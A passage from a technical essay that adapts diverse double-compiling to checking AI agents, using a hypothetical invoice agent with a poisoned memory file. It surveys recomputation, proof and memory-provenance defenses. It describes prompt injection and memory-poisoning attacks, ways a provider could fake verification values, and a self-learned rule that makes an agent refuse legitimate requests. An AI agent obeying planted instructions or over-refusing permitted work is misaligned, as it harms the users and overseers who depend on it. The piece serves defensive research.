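Stage one will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely turn the same source into the same machine code. But if A is clean, both programs follow the instructions in s, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler compares this to a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will produce different files from it, but both files will print 4. When A compiles s, the output is A itself, so stage one must also produce A when it compiles s.

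If A contains Thompson's alteration, stage two won't match A. A inserts the alteration into any compiler it builds, but the tester built stage one with T, so stage two doesn't contain it.

Some makers build a compiler using an older version that has different source code. In that case, the tester compiles the older source in step 2 and the newer source in step 3.

### The proofs and what they assume

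Wheeler gives three proofs. The main one shows that if stage two equals A, then A corresponds exactly to s, which means that A does what s specifies and nothing else. T translates s correctly, so stage one behaves as s specifies. Since s specifies a compiler that can translate s correctly, stage two corresponds exactly to s. If A is the same file as stage two, A corresponds exactly to s as well.

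That proof would be of little use if clean compilers usually failed the comparison. Another proof therefore shows that a clean compiler always passes, given a longer list of assumptions.

| Assumption | Needed to show that a match means A corresponds to s | Needed to show that a clean compiler matches |
|---|---|---|
| T translates s correctly | Yes | Yes |
| s, correctly compiled, is a compiler that can translate s correctly | Yes | No |
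| The tester built stage one as described | Yes | Yes |
| The tester built stage two as described | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate translation of a source corresponds exactly to it (a definition) | Yes | Yes |
| The maker built A by compiling s with a parent compiler, P | No | Yes |
| P corresponds exactly to its own source, here also s | No | Yes |
| When the compiler that s describes compiles s, its output doesn't vary between runs or machines | No | Yes |
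| Two programs that correspond to the same source, and meet the previous condition, give the same output from the same input | No | Yes |
| Compiling means running the compiler on the source and keeping only the finished program (a definition) | No | Yes |

The remaining proof shows that P corresponds to s if an earlier compiler built P from s and translated s correctly. In that case, the tester doesn't have to assume the correspondence.

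The tester also needs a trustworthy comparison program, and the copy of A under test must be the one people run.

T can be slow, full of bugs, or even malicious toward other programs, as long as no flaw in it affects this one compilation. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to alter T so that the change has exactly the same effect on stage two as the alteration in A. The tester can choose T late, keep the choice secret, or repeat the test with several compilers. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, since the attacker must corrupt many programs while the defender needs to protect only a few.

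The program Prover9 found all three proofs, and a separate program checked every step, so errors in the logic are very unlikely. A test can still go wrong in practice if one of the proofs' assumptions is false.

### Four compilers

Wheeler first tested the Tiny C Compiler, with the widely used GCC compiler as T. Stage two didn't match, although nobody had tampered with anything. One cause was a bug that made the Tiny C Compiler use a longer form of some instructions when it compiled itself. The other was two bytes of unused space that the compiler never set, so they held whatever was already in memory. After small repairs to the source, the files were identical.

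The next test used two small Lisp compilers that another researcher had written, one of them deliberately malicious. Both could reproduce themselves, so both passed the control in step 1. DDC's output matched the honest compiler but not the malicious one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which serves no legitimate purpose in a compiler.

The largest test was on the C compiler in GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's compiler as T. It failed at first because the finished program contained the name of the folder where it was built, and because GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, which took a long time to track down. Once both builds used the same folder name and rebuilt everything, stage two matched.

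The GCC result shows that the method scales to a large compiler. Wheeler had to build the copy he tested, because the Fedora project, which distributes a version of Linux, had not recorded enough detail for anyone to recreate the copy it shipped. The result therefore doesn't show that any GCC in public use was clean.

A match therefore shows that A contains nothing that is missing from s. It doesn't show that s is harmless, so someone still has to read s. A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption in the right-hand column of the table is false. With the Tiny C Compiler and GCC, every mismatch had an innocent cause, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but far from proof of an attack.

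An attacker can also exploit gaps between tests. In what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, the attacker adds malicious code to version 2 of the source and removes it from version 3. If the maker uses the compiled version 2 to build version 3, the alteration can survive in the binary, although the sources of versions 1 and 3 are clean. The same could happen with the invoice agent if someone adds the supplier exemption to AGENTS.md on Tuesday, the agent copies it into MEMORY.md, and AGENTS.md matches its baseline again on Wednesday. Wheeler recommends testing every release or, if that costs too much, testing at unpredictable times.

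### Removing the inherited binary

Bootstrappable builds replace the inherited compiler, which DDC keeps and checks. Programmers start with a binary small enough for a person to inspect, use it to build a simple compiler from source, use that to build a better one, and continue until they reach a modern compiler. Since 2022, the Linux distribution Guix has been able to start from a binary of 357 bytes. An attacker then has no old compiler in which to hide an alteration like Thompson's, but could still hide one in the hardware or in the operating system that runs the first steps.

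The work is in finding a sequence of compilers in which each can build the next. The Tiny C Compiler, for example, can build GCC only up to version 4.7, so anyone starting from it has to go through GCC 4.7 to reach newer versions. Some programs, such as the Kotlin compiler and the build tool Gradle, each need the other to be built, so somebody has to break the loop with an older version or a newly written substitute.

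For the invoice agent, the inherited part is MEMORY.md, since each version is based on the previous one. The operator could empty it, delete the daily notes and add back only what a person has read and approved. This removes the exemption even if nobody notices it, but the agent also loses anything useful that nobody adds back.

### What DDC requires, and what an agent offers

DDC requires four things: a source that everyone agrees on, a process that gives the same result every time, an independent second implementation, and an exact test of equality. Whether an agent meets these requirements depends on which part of it the tester wants to check.

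An open-source harness such as OpenClaw has an **agreed source**. The assembly of the context also has one if the operator keeps approved copies of the instruction files and a description of how the loader combines them. A model's reply has none, because no readable text specifies what the model should answer.

**A repeatable process.** Developers can usually make a harness build repeatable by controlling dates, folder names and similar details. Context assembly is also repeatable if the tester records the date, the working directory and any hook output, and supplies them as inputs. Model outputs are much less repeatable. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that sent the same input to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with random choice turned off, and got 80 different outputs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can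 change the last digits. A busy server changes the order depending on what else it is processing. Special software can prevent this on one fixed type of machine, but providers use many types.

A tester can compile the harness with a second compiler, and a programmer can write a second implementation of the loader. A different company's model is not a second implementation in this sense, because nobody built the two models to give the same answers.

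Programs and contexts are sequences of characters, so a computer can check exactly whether two of them are identical. The same check could reject a correct reply, because two correct replies to the same invoice can differ in wording.

The harness and the context meet all four requirements, but the model's reply doesn't reliably meet any of them. If the harness is written in an interpreted language, it has no compiled copy to check. Wheeler notes that the interpreter is normally a compiled binary, so a tester can apply DDC to the interpreter instead.

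### Rebuilding the context with a second loader

The operator could use this to find out what the invoice agent's model received. The design below is an inference from how DDC works, not an experimental result.

1. A programmer who has not worked on the harness writes a second loader from the documentation. It has to reproduce the order of the files, the size limits and any comments that the original strips out.
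2. The operator gives it approved copies of the system prompt, AGENTS.md and the skill, the current MEMORY.md, and the recorded inputs such as the date and the tool list.
3. A separate machine between the harness and the model's provider saves the context that the harness actually sends.
4. A comparison program lists every difference between the rebuilt context and the saved one.

Independent recomputation is simpler than DDC because it needs only one stage. Two correct loaders should produce the same text from the same files, so the tester can compare their outputs directly. In DDC, the compiler's output is another program, which the tester has to run to get something to compare.

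The saved copy must match what the model received. If an altered harness can reach the provider without going through the recording machine, it can send a clean context through that machine and the real one by the other route. The operator should therefore block every other route.

| Where the exemption is | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md or the skill on the agent's machine | An extra line, because the second loader used approved copies |
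| MEMORY.md | No difference, because both contexts contain it |
| Added by the harness | An extra line |
| Added by the operating system as the harness reads MEMORY.md | An extra line, if the second loader gets the clean version of the file |
| In the model | No difference |

The result for an altered harness is the most valuable. The comparison checks what the harness sent, so unlike a hash of the harness's files, it would work even if the attacker altered the harness while it was running.

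An outside auditor could use a second loader without seeing the operator's saved copy. If the provider issues signed receipts with a hash of each request, the auditor can rebuild the request, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. The rebuilt request would have to match the original character for character.

Coding agents would be harder to check than the invoice agent. Claude Code's system prompt is hidden from its users, so an operator would have to record it from a clean installation and update the recording after every release. A session also takes in new text as it runs. When the harness compacts a long conversation, the model writes a summary that no second loader can rebuild.

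Two loaders can also share a mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Wheeler discusses, different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. When one program failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too, perhaps because the same parts of the specification confused everyone. Wheeler argues that this matters little for DDC, where only one input counts and two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same deliberate attack by accident. A loader handles new input every morning, so shared mistakes matter more. For example, if both loaders followed a link from the project folder to a file that an attacker controls, both would load the attacker's text and their contexts would match.

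### Recomputing a model's reply

An auditor can't verify a model's reply by exact comparison, but can check whether the context the operator declared could plausibly have produced it. If someone secretly added text to the context, the reply may contain words that the declared context would not have produced.

Zhou proposes a governance framework that includes replaying agent sessions. A verifier repeats a call from recorded inputs and flags any reply that differs by more than the agent's declared threshold. In tests of nine models from seven providers, repeatability varied by a factor of 5.8, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another.

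The most precise version, Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR, also uses the provider's random numbers. At each step, a model scores every possible next token. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. An auditor with the same model, context and seed can calculate nearly the same totals.

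Suppose the model is about to write either "approve" or "hold" for an invoice with no delivery record. The numbers are invented.

| | Approve | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score, given the declared context | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Noise from the shared seed | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.4 | 4.7 |

The auditor expects "hold". If the real reply says "approve", Token-DiFR records the gap between the totals, 4.7 − 2.4 = 2.3. If the reply says "hold", the gap is zero. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range found in honest runs. In general, the method calculates

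gap = (score of expected token + T × its noise) − (score of actual token + T × its noise)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness affects the choice. The method also caps very large gaps so that a few freak values don't dominate the average.

The auditor can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once instead of one at a time, so checking a reply is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

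Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. They then made one change at a time and measured how well the method separated altered output from honest output, allowing false alarms in 1% of cases. On their measure, a score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

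- When the provider used a cruder version of the model, with weights rounded to 4 bits, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens.
- For the two smaller models, it caught a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens, and lower precision in the model's working memory after 1,000 to 5,000.
- For the 30-billion-parameter model, it could not reliably detect a small change in temperature when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware. It worked again when auditor and provider used the same kind.

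None of these tests added hidden text to the context. The closest one simulated a bug that replaced the model's choice with a random pick from its top candidates 1% of the time. A hidden exemption would similarly change a few important words and leave most others alone. Using the average gap missed the mildest version of the bug in the largest model, but methods that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it. An auditor looking for an exemption should therefore examine the largest gaps as well as the average.

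### Tests with altered prompts

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to detect undisclosed system prompts, among other threats. It compares the model's internal values instead of words. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer in a 258-byte record. A verifier runs the same model on the declared context and reply, and checks whether the values agree closely enough.

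Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their experiments, with no false alarms. This is the best evidence that recomputation can expose hidden text, but the result may not hold for a change as small as one line among thousands of words. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses small deviations such as rounded weights.

TOPLOC shows that the saved values fit the reply and the declared context, but not that the model wrote the reply from that context. A dishonest provider could therefore generate the reply with the exemption in place, run the finished reply through the model again without the exemption, and submit the values from the second run.

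Karvonen and colleagues point out that faking such values takes as much computing as running the right model honestly. That deters a provider who wants to save money by using a cheaper model, but it wouldn't deter someone whose aim is to get a supplier's invoices approved. Token-DiFR is stronger against this second attacker because the words have to match what the declared context and seed produce.

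Random checks can miss a change that affects few replies. If a provider alters a share ε of replies and every altered reply would fail a check, the chance of passing n random checks is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to α, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives the bound in Zhou's paper, ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n). With α at 5%, up to about 3% of replies could still be altered after 100 passed checks. If the exempt supplier sends one invoice in a hundred, the auditor needs about 300 checks. An auditor who already suspects a supplier should start with that supplier's invoices.

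Recomputation detects only text that the operator did not declare. If the operator declares the real MEMORY.md, including the exemption, the auditor's model will approve the same invoices and every check will pass.

### When the auditor can't run the model

Both methods require the model's weights, so they work for open-weight models. A customer of a closed model can only query the provider's service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check for such customers, who compare the service's short answers with those of a copy they trust, such as the developer's own service. This can reveal a router that substitutes a cheaper model, but a dishonest router might recognize the test questions and send them to the genuine model. The check could also miss an exemption for one supplier, which is unlikely to change the answers to general questions.

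A provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it ran the right model without revealing the weights. These proofs used to be far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that one earlier system would take more than a month to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the model's weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. Each proof shows that the reply fits the committed setup. The proof fails if the provider later adds the exemption to its hidden prompt without publishing a new commitment, but the proofs can't detect an exemption that was in the prompt from the start.

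In Song's tests, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds to generate on a GPU, and an ordinary processor could check a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds. Large commercial models have many times more parameters. In tests on five models, the check rejected none of nearly four million pieces of honest computation.

By default, a provider can break the sampling rule for just under half of the tokens in a reply and still pass. With a stricter limit of 10%, a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Even then, Song says the method may miss small changes to the output. Changing an invoice decision from "hold" to "approve" can take a single token.

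Such a proof also shows that a valid computation exists, but not necessarily that it produced the original reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes another sampled proof system, states that its proof of a replay isn't evidence that an earlier run took place. A company could therefore make a payment decision using one context and later produce a proof for a different context, unless the proof has to accompany the decision.

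### Voting among different models

A looser descendant of DDC asks several models to do the same task and compares the results. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes this for computer code, as a response to models that someone has secretly trained to write backdoors. Several models each write a candidate program. Every other model then rates how natural the candidate looks, using the average log probability that it assigns to each token. A candidate's score is

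score(cᵢ) = −(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ), summed over every model j except i

where n is the number of models and L(cᵢ, Mⱼ) is the average log probability that model j gives to candidate i. The system picks the candidate with the lowest score, which is the one that the other models find most natural.

McDanel reports no experiments and names two assumptions. The models must have different origins, so that they don't share a hidden flaw, and the malicious part must be fairly large compared with the whole program. The second assumption is a serious limitation because a small backdoor barely changes the average score. If a backdoor takes up 20 of a program's 1,000 tokens, and the other models score each of those 20 tokens 5 units higher than usual, the program's average score rises by only 20 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.1, which ordinary differences in style could easily hide.

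The value of voting also depends on how often models fail together. Suppose an attack succeeds against each of three models 10% of the time. It succeeds against a majority in 2.8% of cases if the models fail independently, but in 10% if they always fail together, in which case the extra models add no protection.

Experiments with planted text suggest that models from different companies share weaknesses. The refined wording in *Hidden in Memory*, for example, worked on GPT-5.5 even though the search for it had used other models. But models don't always fail together. In the notice-board tests, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reported the harmful messages. Requiring two of three models to raise an alarm would have discarded Claude's warning whenever the other two raised none, so for security, one credible objection should be enough to hold a payment.

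Voting does little to catch the exemption in MEMORY.md if every model reads the same file, because three models that accept the exemption as a normal business rule will all approve the invoice. The operator should give the other models AGENTS.md and the invoice but not the agent's notes.

A second model from another company is much more useful if someone has altered the invoice agent's model. An attacker is unlikely to control both, so the unaltered model should hold invoices that the altered one wrongly approves. Unaltered models will also disagree about some invoices, so a person who knows the business has to review each disagreement and decide which model was wrong.

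## Verifying memory that is meant to change

Withholding the notes from a second model keeps them from influencing that model's judgment, but the invoice agent still needs its notes to do its job. The agent also rewrites the file every day, so it can't be checked against a fixed baseline.

The operator can check whether text from a given source is permitted to direct a payment, instead of whether the notes match an approved text. Those permissions stay the same while the notes change. For example, the agent may use a supplier's email to learn how the supplier numbers its invoices, but not to decide how carefully the company checks them.

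### Origin, labels and truth

To apply such a rule, the harness needs provenance, a record of where each piece of stored text came from and what it was derived from. Information-flow control uses this record. The harness gives data a trust label when it arrives, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and checks the labels before a sensitive action. If a note combines a trusted purchase order with an untrusted email, the note is untrusted. The principle that low-trust input must not raise the trust of the result dates to Kenneth Biba's 1977 work.

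A memory entry can be authentic and unaltered but still untrue. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for keeping agents' shared memory up to date, gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that remains traceable after someone has cancelled the booking. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that tamper-evident formats can reveal whether a memory entry has changed, but not whether it is harmful.

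For the invoice agent, a perfect record could show that the supplier exemption came from a supplier's email and that nobody has edited it since, but not whether the finance department had agreed to it. The operator may not need to know that, though, because a supplier has no authority to grant the exemption.

### Why the agent's paraphrase defeats simpler checks

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that most defenses rely on signals an attacker can change. Louck calls such signals malleable, and uses "laundering" for any step that hides an untrusted origin while preserving the effect of the text. There are three such steps:

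- **Paraphrase.** The agent reads the email and writes the exemption in its own words.
- **Tool echo.** A trusted tool, such as the company's accounting system, returns text that an outsider put there.
- **Faked agreement.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that it looks confirmed.

A content scanner looks for text that seems malicious, so it may miss an attack that has been paraphrased. Louck had a language model score memories for maliciousness from 0 to 100 and tried different cutoffs. With a cutoff loose enough to allow every legitimate action, 26% of laundered attacks succeeded. Among the cutoffs that kept the attack success rate below 5%, the best allowed only a third of legitimate actions.

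In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six models condense earlier sessions into useful memories, without telling them to keep track of sources. On cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, 96–100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. A content filter cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 93% to 20%, but it also blocked half of the actions that users had confirmed. It had no effect on a set of attacks with more indirect wording.

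Content screening may still be worth having. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports that stricter rules for saving memories, combined with a screen on what the agent retrieves, greatly reduced attacks through email with little loss of usefulness. But one of the paper's example attacks is an email announcing a colleague's new address, which a screen can't verify from the text alone.

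Simple lineage, which records that a note came from an email, seems to solve this, but it fails when the link is missing. The system then has to choose a default. Louck tested both:

| When the origin is unclear | Paraphrase attacks succeeding | Tool-echo attacks succeeding | Legitimate actions of unclear origin allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the note | 78% | 74% | 100% |
| Distrust the note | 0% | 74% | 0% |

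Changing the default doesn't stop tool echo, because the link is present and leads to a trusted tool.

Telling the model to check where its memories came from is also not enough. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, gave nine open-weight models that instruction and banned them from emailing any address the user hadn't supplied in the current session. The attack still succeeded 78% of the time, so the check has to run outside the model.

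### Binding authority to origin

Louck's scheme, published in June 2026, uses a monitor, an ordinary program that sits between the agent, its memory and its tools.

1. When text enters memory, the monitor labels it by the channel it came through, whatever the text says about itself. Text from the user or a trusted tool may support an action. The agent's own notes may inform it. Text from outside may not support any consequential action, such as a payment or a changed setting.
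2. Anything derived from untrusted text is also untrusted, including the agent's summaries. A trusted tool's output is untrusted if any input to that call was.
3. Before a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters for security, such as the payee. If untrusted memory supplied that value, the action needs support from two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user.
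4. The monitor records its decisions in a log that reveals later edits.

The user's approval works once and covers one exact action, so an attacker can't get a payment approved and then swap the payee. Two sources count as independent only if different organizations or departments administer them and they don't draw on the same data. In a test where an attacker controlled two sources in the same domain, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against a monitor that only counted sources, and never against one that checked their domains. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time against either monitor.

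The rule in step 2 stops paraphrasing from helping the attacker. But the monitor still has to identify what a note was derived from, and simple lineage fails at the same point. For tools, Louck counts every input to the call without estimating which ones mattered. To be safe, a monitor would have to count every input to the model in the same way. The invoice agent reads outside mail every morning, so nearly all its notes would be untrusted, including the useful ones about invoice numbers.

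Xu and colleagues reduce this cost by matching the label to the risk of the action. Their ranking, from least to most authority, is unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A memory can contain several claims, and for each one:

authority(claim) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support it

The agent can look something up on the basis of external text, but it needs a recorded confirmation from the user to make a purchase, send a message or change login details. For example, it can use an email's description of a numbering scheme to find an invoice, but not to pay it. In the reported tests, no unauthorized high-risk action was carried out, and actions with a recorded confirmation still ran.

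### What the machine check covers

Louck modeled the scheme in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave, and used a program called TLC to examine every state the model could reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two trusted sources.

When the gate relied on content or on derivation links that an attacker could break, TLC found a sequence in which the agent stored untrusted text, paraphrased it, and then took an unauthorized action based on it. TLC also found a violation when the monitor didn't record the origin of each memory entry as it was written. With the full scheme, all 3,270 reachable states were safe.

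To extend the result to larger systems, Louck defined a set of safe conditions and used TLC to confirm that no single step could break them. Louck argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions, but the general case has no machine-checked proof yet. A separate exhaustive test of the actual monitor covered 120 configurations of the action rule and 64 combinations of supporting sources.

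The guarantee assumes that the monitor labels each channel correctly. If an intruder takes over the accounting system, its output still counts as trusted, although it provides only one of the two sources an action needs. An intruder who controls the monitor can write any label, so the guarantee doesn't extend to loader-level compromise. It also doesn't cover ordinary answers, so untrusted memory can still slant a report the agent writes for the finance manager.

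### Measured protection and cost

Louck compared five approaches on eight models. "Laundered" is the average over the three laundering steps.

| Approach | Direct attacks succeeding | Laundered attacks succeeding | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted support | Legitimate actions allowed without asking, no trusted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
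| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The zero attack success rates for origin-bound authority follow almost directly from its design, since the tests gave the monitor correct labels. The results with Mem0, a memory system that rewrites what it stores, are more informative. The attack succeeded in half of 96 trials without the monitor and in none with it. The agent completed the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without the monitor. The labels survived because the monitor kept them in its own records, outside the text that Mem0 rewrote.

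A company would notice the drawback in the last column, because every legitimate action that relies on outside information without two trusted sources stops and waits for a person. Louck didn't measure how often that would happen in a real workplace. In the tests, removing the option to support outside information with trusted sources reduced the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

Each decision took 1.3 millionths of a second, while asking a model to judge the content took about two seconds.

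### MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes the lineage system that Louck's comparison imitates. The user, agent or tool that writes a memory entry signs it with a private key. The system drops any entry without a valid signature, which stops someone who edits the memory store directly but lacks a key. Each entry also lists the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new entry.

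Trust runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly:

trust(new entry) = max of trust(parent), over parents with weight > τ

where τ is a threshold the operator sets. If no parent passes the threshold, the entry counts as trusted. Before a sensitive action, a gate checks the trust levels of the memories that the action relies on.

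The weights can come from a second model that judges influence, and small losses then add up. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the judged influence starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each rewriting:

| Rewriting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. If the invoice agent rewrote its notes every weekday morning, an exemption that arrived on Monday would count as trusted the following Monday. These weights are assumptions chosen to show the problem, and nobody has measured how fast they shrink in practice. The simplest setting avoids the problem by giving every entry in the context a weight of 1, but then a single email makes everything written after it untrusted.

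Ouyang and Hou tested the system with scripted versions of three attacks. Signatures alone stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. The tests with live models used small samples. GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without the defense and in none with it. Each write took about 0.2 milliseconds.

They also scripted three successful attacks on the weak points of their own design: an entry that omits its untrusted parent, a parent whose influence the judge scores too low, and the long chain of rewritings. Stricter settings stopped all three, but a user's own direct reminder to perform a sensitive action then needed a fresh confirmation, because it also had no parent entry.

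MemLineage reduces unnecessary blocking by giving each parameter of an action its own rule about which sources may supply it. The gate can also replace an attacker's value with one from a trusted source. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted text, blocking the whole action whenever untrusted text was present saved none of the user's intended actions. The per-parameter rules saved 9 and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

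### Typed memory and the review inbox

Labels leave the notes as free text and restrict what the agent does with them. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, restrict the notes themselves. The agent can write whatever it likes to a candidate store, but the harness doesn't load that store into later sessions. A program promotes a candidate to trusted memory only if it meets all of these conditions:

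- It fits a predefined type of entry.
- Its source is on the permitted list.
- It applies only where it should, for example to one user.
- Its authority is below a set maximum.
- It expires within a set time.

The model can propose a memory entry but can't approve it. Each entry must fit a permitted type, and no type allows commands, permissions, policy changes or free-form instructions for the future. For the invoice agent, the types might be a supplier's numbering format and a contact for freight charges.

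Zha and Wang report that typed memory and their other defenses together blocked every attack they had demonstrated on one agent framework without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no figures for usefulness or delay. They acknowledge that typed memory may make notes less expressive. For example, an agent couldn't record that a supplier's invoices tend to be wrong in the week after a price change unless someone had defined a type for it in advance.

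Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an experimental feature called *Auto Memory* that lets the user decide which of its proposed changes to keep. The feature is off by default. When enabled, it reads past sessions in the background and drafts changes to memory and new skills. The drafts stay in an inbox until the user applies or discards them, and no session loads them before that. The background process can't edit active memory files, settings or the project's instruction file. The main agent can still edit memory files without going through the inbox when the user tells it to remember something.

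The inbox suits a developer who interacts with the agent directly. It uses only sessions with at least ten messages from the user, and an unattended invoice agent has none. A company could build a similar inbox and have the finance department review it, but someone who approves thirty harmless notes a week may approve the next one without reading it closely.

### The supplier exemption in each scheme

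Suppose an email from the supplier states that its invoices no longer need the second check. The harness might copy that sentence into memory, or the agent might read the email and write in its own words that the supplier is exempt.

A gate that checks only payees and amounts would miss both, because the exemption removes a step and those values still come from the invoice and the purchase order. To catch it, the operator has to make the step visible to the gate, for example by having the payment tool require either a delivery record or an explicit waiver, and treating the waiver as a value that needs authorization. In the table, each scheme that uses a gate is assumed to be set up this way. These outcomes follow from the designs and are not test results.

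| Scheme | Sentence copied from the email | Agent's own note about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Origin-bound authority | Untrusted, so it can't authorize the waiver | Inherits the untrusted label, with the same result |
| MemLineage, default settings | External, so the gate refuses the waiver | Refused if the link to the email is strong, allowed if it is weak or missing |
| MemLineage, strict settings | Refused | Refused, even without a link |
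| Typed memory | Stays in the candidate store, because no type permits a change of policy | Same |
| Review inbox | Waits for a reviewer | Waits for a reviewer, but looks more like something the agent learned |

Typed memory is the only one of these that doesn't depend on tracing the note back to the email. Its weakness is that the exemption can go in a "remarks" field if one of the permitted types has one.

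The results in the first three rows depend largely on the payment tool's own requirement. If the tool allowed no waiver, the exemption would have no effect, whatever its label. Allowing no waiver is the simplest defense when the operator knows in advance which step someone might try to remove.

### A harmful rule with a correct origin

A memory entry can have a legitimate origin and still be wrong. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies agents whose memory contains permissions that nobody granted, even though no attacker was involved. Suppose the finance manager waives the second check once, during a warehouse strike, and the agent notes that the supplier is exempt. The note comes from a trusted person's real instruction, but it omits that the waiver applied only once.

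In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026), Noor and Jiang tested a harder case, Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which protects an agent by learning from attacks. After each session, a model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a security rule that SED applies in later sessions.

The researchers hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private chat channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the session harmful. But SED often wrote a rule that was too broad and treated adding people to channels as suspect even when an authorized user asked for it.

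Over ten runs with SED's ordinary memory, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one such incident, it completed 18 of the 50 and refused at least one in every run. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and SED still blocked the original attack in all 60 attempts. After later harmless sessions, the success rate recovered only to about 60–65%, and SED never deleted the rule.

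The attacker hadn't touched SED's memory. Five attempts to corrupt it more directly failed, including forged evidence meant to fool the judge. The defense itself wrote the rule, based on a real incident, so a signature on the rule would be valid.

Origin-bound authority doesn't help much either. If applied strictly, it would mark the rule as untrusted because SED derived it from a session containing an attacker's text. But SED derives every rule it learns from such attacks this way, so discarding them all would disable the defense. The gate is also designed to stop unauthorized actions, not the refusals this rule causes.

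Two fixes based on the rule's content did better. In one, the model that writes the rule is also given a similar but legitimate request. In the other, a program checks whether the rule distinguishes authorized requests from outside ones, and a model tests the rule on eight invented legitimate requests. Rules that are too broad are sent back to be narrowed, up to twice.

| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
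|---|---|---|
| After the incident, no fix | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the breadth check | 88% | 60% |
| Without the incident | 100% | 100% |

(The 52% comes from a separate batch of runs from the 18 out of 50, which is 36%. The same test varied that much.)

Neither fix removed the problem, and the agent sometimes refused legitimate requests even when the rule was correctly worded. The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted it, so SED had no incident to learn from. But Noor and Jiang also saw SED's judge mark harmless sessions as harmful, such as one in which the agent added an internal colleague, and that mistake can lead to a rule without any attack. They didn't measure how often this happens.

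An invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. After a real fraud involving changed bank details, it might write itself a rule to hold every invoice with new bank details. Honest suppliers who switch banks would then stop getting paid. Someone has to try the new rule on ordinary invoices before the agent adopts it.

### Logs that keep what they record

If a bad note gets through, the operator needs to know when it arrived and what it affected. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Louck's log does this with a chain of hashes, built the same way as the value in a TPM register. MemLineage arranges its hashes in a tree, so an outsider can confirm that an entry is in the log without reading the rest. Deleting a memory adds a marker giving the reason, and the log still proves that the original entry existed.

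Unlike a TPM register, the log is an ordinary file, so someone who controls it could alter an old entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make this detectable, the company can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every night. The auditor learns nothing about the notes, but if anyone, including the company, later alters an entry that the hash covers, the recalculated hash won't match the auditor's copy.

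A log doesn't stop an attack. When Louck removed it from the scheme, neither the attack rate nor usefulness changed. Its value comes afterwards.

### How far back to restore

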